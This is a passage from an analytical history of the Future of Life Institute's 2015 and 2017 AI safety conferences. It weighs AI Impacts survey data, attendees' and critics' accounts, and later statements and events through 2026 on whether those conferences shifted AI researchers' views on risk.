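Those 29 respondents are the closest thing to a baseline for mainstream AI opinion before Puerto Rico, but the group is so small that one person answering 100% instead of 0% would have raised its mean by more than three percentage points. The sample may also have lacked sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were missing.

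Surveys from before 2015 included no question about whether society should do more safety research, so nobody knows how AI researchers would have answered then. But some had worried about intelligent machines long before. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

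### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which had an FLI grant, began a more useful series of surveys in 2016. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. This was a much better way to find ordinary ML researchers than inviting people to discuss AI risk.

The first survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, sixteen months after Puerto Rico and about seven months before Asilomar. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) thank FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy for their support and Bostrom for inspiring the work. So FLI and its allies helped to pay for the main evidence on whether opinion changed after FLI's conferences. Their involvement is a reason to read the questions carefully, but it can't easily explain a change in answers between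 years, because AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions the same and people close to the risk theorists ran every round.

The table combines the 2016 results with those in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors contacted | NIPS and ICML | NeurIPS and ICML | Six leading venues |
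| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Society should prioritise safety research more or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The largest change is in the answers about safety research. AI Impacts asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to how much society already did. In 2016, 35% answered "more" and 14% "much more". In 2022 "more" was still at 35%, but "much more" had risen to 33%. Random assignment of questions meant that only 167 people answered this one in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Sampling error could therefore move either figure by six to eight points, but it is very unlikely to account for a gap of twenty. (The 2017 paper reported 48% for 2016, and later analyses give 49%.)

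The surveys show less clearly what respondents were supporting. AI Impacts defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Its examples were making algorithms easier to interpret, proving software correct, policy research, and work on long-term existential risks. A researcher who wanted better debugging tools and had no interest in superintelligence could therefore answer "much more". Respondents were also comparing against current effort, which grew between 2016 and 2022. Someone whose ideal amount of safety research stayed the same should have wanted a smaller increase by 2022, so the rise in support probably understates the change in what researchers wanted.

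In another question, closer to the risk theorists' argument, AI Impacts quoted a passage Stuart Russell published in 2014, which ends with the warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2016, about 8% of respondents thought this problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 63% thought it less valuable. By 2022 the share who thought it more valuable had risen to 27%, but a larger share, 40%, still thought it less valuable. The wording may have changed slightly between the surveys, since one answer is listed as "an important problem" in the 2016 results and "a very important problem" in 2022.

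In 2023, 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many respondents evidently wanted more safety research but did not think the public understood the danger. Several signatories of the 2015 letter had held much the same view.

### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The answers about catastrophe changed much less. AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines would one day do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, as Müller and Bostrom had. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys, so researchers seem to have become less hopeful but no more afraid.

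A median can hide a minority with strong views. If nine people say 2% and one says 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.8%. In 2022 the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 14%, with a quarter of respondents answering zero and 48% answering 10% or more. In 2023 the mean was 9%. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had averaged 8% a decade earlier, though they were asked about a somewhat less capable machine. On this rough comparison, mainstream researchers were about as worried in 2023 as the most-cited ones had been before FLI existed.

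A separate survey shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and got 524 replies, or 20%, which they reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Unlike the other surveyors, they asked about machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. AI Impacts warned that changes of this kind made many of the results hard to compare. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, which, if the surveys were comparable, would mean that concern fell by more than half after Asilomar and recovered completely by 2022.

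In 2022 AI Impacts added questions asking directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for AI in general and 10% for people failing to control AI. The second risk is only part of the first, so its probability can't be higher. Different people answered each version, and the mismatch suggests that a median of 5% is weak evidence. The 2022 questions have no equivalents from 2016. A later round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, extends the series to 2024.

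Given the response rates, worried people may have answered more often. AI Impacts kept risk out of its invitations, and in 2023 it offered $50 for a completed survey. Grace's stronger reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, is that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. It also suggests that a researcher could reach 5% without following the debate that FLI had tried to encourage.

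### Why the rise is hard to credit to the conferences

Measuring the conferences' effect would require knowing how opinion would have changed without them, and no survey has a comparison group that could show this. The whole field could read the open letter, and AI Impacts first surveyed researchers after it came out, so any change it caused in 2015 is already included in the 2016 figures.

The conferences' guests were too few to account for the later rise by themselves. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people in 2022, roughly half of the authors at the two venues. Even if all 158 people recorded at Asilomar had been among the full 8,500 or so, and every one had switched to wanting more safety research, the share wanting more would have risen by less than two percentage points. Any larger effect had to spread through students, papers, newspapers or funders, and the people involved in each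 had other reasons to take up the subject between 2016 and 2022. Language models improved greatly, critics documented biased systems, Open Philanthropy paid for safety research, and Russell published a book on the problem.

The researchers surveyed also changed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reporting the 2023 results, found that respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so about half had started after both conferences. The figures could therefore rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, if veterans made up 40% of the 2022 respondents and 49% of them were in favour, as in 2016, while 82% of newcomers were in favour, the total would be 69%. The conferences might have helped to attract such newcomers by making safety respectable, but the boom in AI drew far more people to the field.

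The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys partly tests how much publicity matters. In those fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, FLI called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and leading researchers signed the statement on extinction. The year by which researchers gave even odds of machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who wanted more safety research barely changed, and the mean chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome fell. If so much attention had so little effect on these two answers, two private meetings and a mild letter are unlikely to have caused most of the earlier rise. Early publicity may have mattered more, though, because the people who were easiest to persuade had perhaps already been persuaded by 2022.

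According to AI Impacts, respondents educated in Asia gave higher median chances of extinction or disempowerment in 2023 than respondents overall. Most of the Asilomar guests were American or European, so people educated in Asia should have been less worried if the conferences had been a major source of concern. This is weak evidence, since many of them had later moved abroad and no one has published how each region's answers changed from 2016.

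Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether opinion shifted because researchers changed their minds or because new people joined the field. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 2016 respondents but could match only 49 of them, and reported mainly on their forecasts. AI Impacts contacted earlier respondents again in 2022 for a similar comparison. It has also released anonymised answers. If these include how long each person has worked in the field, analysts could compare the long-serving researchers in the 2022 survey with the 2016 respondents.

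Isolating the conferences' effect would require records that only FLI is likely to have. FLI surveyed the Asilomar guests before they arrived and again at the meeting, so responses to any principle worded the same way in both surveys would show how far opinion moved over the weekend. Researchers who accepted an invitation but had to cancel could fairly be compared with those who came. The effect of the grants could be estimated by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off in the FLI panel's 2015 ranking of finalists, since their proposals were of similar quality. But with only 37 awards, this comparison could detect only a very large effect.

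## How participants, reporters and scholars have judged the conferences

Attendees, and the reporters and scholars who have since written about the conferences, can say what seemed to change, even though surveys can't separate the conferences' effects from those of everything else that happened in AI after 2015. Most of the early witnesses had something to gain. FLI depended on donors, MIRI was about to ask for money, and Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for the grants. Their accounts are most useful where they are specific or awkward for the witness.

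### FLI and its funders

Tegmark wrote in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) annual report for 2015 that he was delighted "to have helped the beneficial AI movement go mainstream". FLI said the Puerto Rico conference aimed to draw attention to the problems advanced AI might bring and to get talented people to solve them. It listed three big results: the open letter, the research priorities document and Musk's $10 million. The meeting was cheap for what it brought in. FLI spent $2.9 million that year, of which 5%, or about $145,000, went to conferences, mostly this one.

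FLI was reporting to donors, whom it thanked by name, so it counted signatures and over a thousand news articles, but it didn't name any researcher who had changed their mind.

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gave the purpose a different emphasis, saying he had wanted AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once. He also recalled that FLI had collected research ideas and asked for comments on them before the meeting, and that Russell, Dewey, Kramár and Mallah had condensed them into a document for the guests to discuss. This detail matters more than his view that the conference was a success because, if he is right, the ML researchers in San Juan were reacting to an existing draft. That makes it hard to call the document a result of the conference, though some of those researchers may have sent in ideas beforehand.

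Open Philanthropy came closest to claiming that the conference changed minds. Explaining its 2016 grant of $100,000 to FLI for general support, it wrote that the meeting, which its staff had attended, drew prominent people who had not publicly shown concern about AI safety before, and that many of them appeared to treat the problem as more serious afterwards. The foundation didn't name these people or say what they now believed, and FLI's staff reviewed the write-up before it went online.

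According to the same write-up, FLI wanted to branch out into a news service and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy had reservations about both, partly because it thought FLI's achievement on AI had been to bring the subject "attention and credibility", and other causes might need something else. That view of FLI's achievement is roughly what the legitimacy reading predicts, and it comes from a friendly funder. But Open Philanthropy also thought more conferences would help AI researchers have "more reasonable conversations" about possible risks, which leaves room for the researchers to contribute ideas of their own.

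### MIRI's turning point

Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, called the Puerto Rico conference that January the turning point in a post for MIRI on 16 July 2015, the day before a fundraiser. He expected some people to look back on it as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment. By his count, fewer than five people in the world had been working on alignment full-time a year earlier.

Soares arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he reported "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", which is a weaker claim. Someone who thought superintelligence a fantasy could still agree that many challenges lay ahead, and several people who signed the open letter seem to have held roughly that view. Soares may have heard stronger agreement than he wrote down.

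His more concrete evidence is that Russell and Selman had both just become research advisers to MIRI. Russell was already worried about superintelligence, but Selman had played it down to Popular Science in January. Selman may have become more worried over the next six months, or he may have thought that MIRI's mathematics deserved a computer scientist's advice whether or not its fears were justified.

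MIRI used the new interest to expand its existing programme. It had three researchers, and two more had agreed to join. That summer it ran six workshops to introduce people to its open problems, and a fellowship to find more people who could do "MIRI-style" research. If ML researchers had taken over the agenda in San Juan, MIRI would have had some reason to change direction, but Soares described no such change. In MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), his colleague Malo Bourgon gave equal weight to the conference and the response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as sources of the growing interest.

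The optimism did not last. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What the AI researchers said had changed

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, has the best early interviews with people who attended the Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark, who hosted it, told the magazine that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. He said that by the time Bostrom spoke, on the second afternoon, "people were ready to listen to each other".

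The AI researchers said they had changed their minds about how hard AI would be. Mitchell said that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew, and that he no longer did. He said machines are very far from intelligence if the brain relies on a million separate tricks, such as one for smell and another for faces, but may be much closer if it relies on a couple of dozen general mechanisms that work together. Mitchell thought the second possibility had become more plausible because computer vision had become fairly good without anybody building a million tricks.

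Russell said nearly all the contemporaries he had talked to could point to progress they hadn't expected. His own example was a video of a four-legged robot regaining its balance after one of its designers kicks it. Selman recalled the mood at the 2009 AAAI panel as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

All three men had attended the conference, yet they named vision systems and robots as the causes. They weren't raising money and had no obvious reason to hide FLI's influence. Their remarks suggest that deep learning had already made AI researchers willing to discuss the long term, and that FLI held its meeting when they were ready to attend. But the remarks don't explain why researchers came to see human-level AI as dangerous, which is a separate judgment from thinking it feasible.

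### Breaking the taboo

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, went to Asilomar as a sympathetic guest with no background in AI. He described the conference as partly "a coming-out party" for work on AI safety. The audience particularly liked a talk that urged researchers to stop treating the subject as taboo. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

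The confidentiality rules kept Alexander from naming the speaker, so nobody can check the story. If it is typical, however, a conference could have a large effect without changing anyone's opinion, and one should look for more than changed opinions. Neither man needed persuading, but each needed to know that the other wouldn't think less of him. Seeing a room full of eminent people applaud a call to break the taboo would reassure both of them at once. This effect would fit both readings, because the professor is relying on the standing of the people in the room but will then work on a safety problem he chose himself.

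Alexander said openly that FLI got sceptics to come by offering a few days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so that guests could tell their friends they had come for the other topics. He thought this had worked very well, and that the meeting had made it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

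His suggestion that some of the consensus was for show is the most damaging thing any sympathetic attendee has said about Asilomar. He was partly joking and was guessing at the organisers' motives, but he supported the cause and enjoyed the conference, so he had nothing to gain by saying it.

### Those who thought it premature

Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford and an AI pioneer, told The New Yorker that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Etzioni argued more cautiously. He accepted that the field would one day have to face profound questions, and had written about them decades before, but had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He said nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. He accepted that he might be wrong, but wanted to see evidence.

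Etzioni's argument also depends on uncertainty about what an advanced system will look like. If nobody knows, researchers can't tell which of today's problems it will have, and may spend years solving the wrong ones. Meanwhile, the alarm is immediate and may be directed at the scientists whose work is needed to make AI useful. FLI did at least include this side of the debate. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Etzioni and LeCun were both at Asilomar, along with Bostrom, whose book "some would argue" had a fear-mongering effect on the debate.

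Russell replied that breakthroughs can come overnight, and that as far as he knew nobody had proved that the risk theorists' problems weren't real. The second point is unfair, since the person raising an alarm should normally supply the proof, but the first has better support. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research and at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that could caption photographs, with results such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio answered that the network was only associating objects with words and didn't understand what it saw, though he then conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing.

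AI has since advanced so fast that Feigenbaum's "eons" looks badly wrong. The worry about solving the wrong problems has held up better, because MIRI's 2015 agenda concerned machines that reason by formal proof, while companies went on to build trained networks. The sceptics' mistake about timing doesn't make the research that FLI promoted in 2015 useful.

### A small circle with money

Scholars of AI ethics have made a different complaint, arguing that a few rich donors and the institutes they supported decided what would count as a serious problem with AI. Blue and Hogan's criticism of the Asilomar guest list is one version of this argument.

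The best evidence for this view is in the conferences' own records. Tallinn funded the Puerto Rico meeting, MIRI and FHI. An FHI researcher co-wrote the priorities that guided grant applicants, and Bostrom then won the largest grant. The New Yorker reported that Bostrom's institute "was helping to evaluate the proposals". The magazine may have meant only Dewey, who worked at FHI and helped FLI run the competition, and there is no sign that he had a say over Bostrom's application. But a public science agency would normally keep an applicant's close colleagues out of the process altogether.

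Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the wider field grew in a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe an interlinked community that sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, its own research, and prize competitions. These activities could reinforce one another. For example, a student might read on a forum that AI is the world's most important problem, and a careers adviser from the same circle might recommend a safety group. Funders who read the forum might then pay for the group's research, and forum members might discuss the results as evidence. This account fits part of FLI's grant list well, including the projects by people in effective altruism, but it fits Dietterich and Veloso poorly, because they had long careers outside that community and didn't need its approval.

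Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further the same year in *The TESCREAL bundle*. They traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people building such systems use the language of safety to avoid answering for harm to marginalised groups. Both have a stake, as Gebru founded an institute that studies present harms and Torres is a former insider of the movement. The link to transhumanism is public, and Bostrom told The New Yorker that it was his own background. An argument's origins don't settle whether it is true, but they may help explain who found it compelling enough to fund and whom the funders invited.

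FLI's defenders can point to its work on nearer-term problems, but this defence is weaker than it looks. Half of the 2015 priorities concerned such problems. Later that year FLI, Russell and Toby Walsh organised an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed, and Brynjolfsson led another on inequality in the digital economy. At Asilomar, Alexander kept hearing about systems whose decisions can't be explained, and imagined a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out. But he also thought that such topics made it easier for sceptics to sit through an afternoon on superintelligence.

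Survey experiments published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025 suggest that talk of catastrophe doesn't crowd out public concern about present harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI wiping out humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the scholars' complaint is mainly about guest lists, research money and politicians' time, which are all limited, and the experiments didn't measure the effect on those.

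Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose centre Tallinn had co-founded, wrote within weeks of the Puerto Rico meeting that it might prove pivotal. He added that the public "also needs to be represented in the discussions and decisions". When FLI held the Asilomar conference two years later, it again invited a group of experts.

### Bostrom's fear of dilution

Some risk theorists had the opposite worry. By late 2015 most researchers who had taken an interest in AI's effects were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. When The New Yorker asked Bostrom about this, he was dismayed. He feared that such work would "swallow up" the longer-term concerns, though he conceded that it might be useful to build bridges.

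A field can come to neglect a problem in this way without anyone rejecting it. Newcomers choose topics they can publish on, "safety" comes to mean ordinary reliability, and outsiders see a busy field and assume that someone is working on superintelligence. Judging by the rules of its second grant competition, FLI came to share this fear.

The numbers are more reassuring than Bostrom's remark suggests. Soares's figure for 2014 is fewer than five people working on alignment full-time. If a thousand researchers then joined a broader safety field and only 1% of them took up the long-term problem, the number working on it would more than triple. Their share of the field would fall sharply, and a risk theorist looking at conference programmes would feel outnumbered. But this would be dilution only if the long-term problem needs a certain share of everyone's attention rather than a certain number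 of people.

### Testimony and books from 2026

Musk, who spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, testified under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that on his first day of testimony he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and attributed the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines that might be sentient. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said he warned President Obama about AI in 2015 and talked about its safety to "anyone and everyone".

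In this version the worry was Musk's own, and he took it to other people. He had a legal reason to say so, since he was trying to show that he had founded OpenAI for humanity's benefit. Still, his account fits the earlier evidence that he didn't need FLI's letter to persuade him. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the trial also made public text messages, emails and the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the dispute was over OpenAI's later turn towards profit, and the press accounts reveal little about what happened in San Juan.

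*Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises most of the research in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind, but notes that Mallaby writes "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he means the Future of Humanity Institute. The slip is small, but FLI hosted the Puerto Rico conference and FHI claimed authorship of its technical agenda, so confusing them obscures the difference between running the meeting and deciding what it was about.

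### From the 2015 letter to the 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the public to support a prohibition on superintelligence, a much stronger measure than research. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives FLI's announcement and the full 30-word statement. The table compares the statement with the 2015 letter from Russell and colleagues. The dangers listed for the statement come from the introduction to FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

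| | 2015 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Request | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | A prohibition on developing superintelligence |
| Until when | No limit | Until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
| Dangers | "Potential pitfalls" | Lost jobs, freedom and control; security risks; possibly extinction |
| People FLI put forward | Mostly AI researchers and founders of AI companies | Scientists, clergy, politicians, actors and royalty |
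| Signatures | 11,251 | 71,390 on the statement's site; 134,015 on FLI's |

The 2015 letter could win nearly everyone's support because it didn't require anyone to give anything up. Fortune (2025) described the new letter as "squarely aimed" at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, and the 2015 signatories were divided over it.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both. Russell had been worried all along, but Hinton's views had changed much more. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and that he was in the "hopeless" camp on whether it would be a force for good. He is not on the attendance list for either FLI conference. He and Bengio have both said that the language models of 2022 and 2023 were what alarmed them, so the two most eminent converts on the 2025 list are poor evidence of the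 conferences' influence.

Musk and Hassabis signed in 2015 but had evidently not signed the new statement when the forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged them to. The post argued that they should sign because both had said they would slow down if they could. Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, launched a superintelligence team at Microsoft two weeks after the statement came out. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that he wanted to make sure the technology served humanity. LeCun was still criticising warnings about AI danger, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

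FLI changed what it was asking for, so these men did not break a promise. LeCun had told reporters in 2015 that the fears were exaggerated, and the text he signed was consistent with that view.

The signatories also interpret the 2025 text differently. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the text does call for a prohibition, and the strong public buy-in it requires isn't a safety measure. Bengio discussed what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue it at all. Tegmark announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's poll had found that 5% supported the current lack of regulation, but someone could want both regulation and a race. He could have made a stronger case with the 64% who thought that nobody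 should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

FLI had also changed its audience. In 2015 it wanted AI researchers to tell the world that safety was a respectable subject. Ten years later, *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*, in The Independent, quotes FLI's side as saying that the fight is no longer "nerds versus the nerds". This partly answers the old complaint that FLI left out the public, although the public again got a finished text to sign.

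By July 2026, leaders who had signed the same letter in 2015 were publishing rival plans. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test the most advanced models before release. Ten days later Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, another signer, argued for open models, which anyone can download, saying they give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools.

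That same month, employees of the AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is much milder than FLI's prohibition, since it leaves open whether anyone should ever use the tools. Willison (2026) noted that Sutskever signed. An early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 47% of them from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, are near the top. Two signatories further down now work at Google: Krakovna, who co-founded FLI, and Kramár, who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and contributed to its research priorities.
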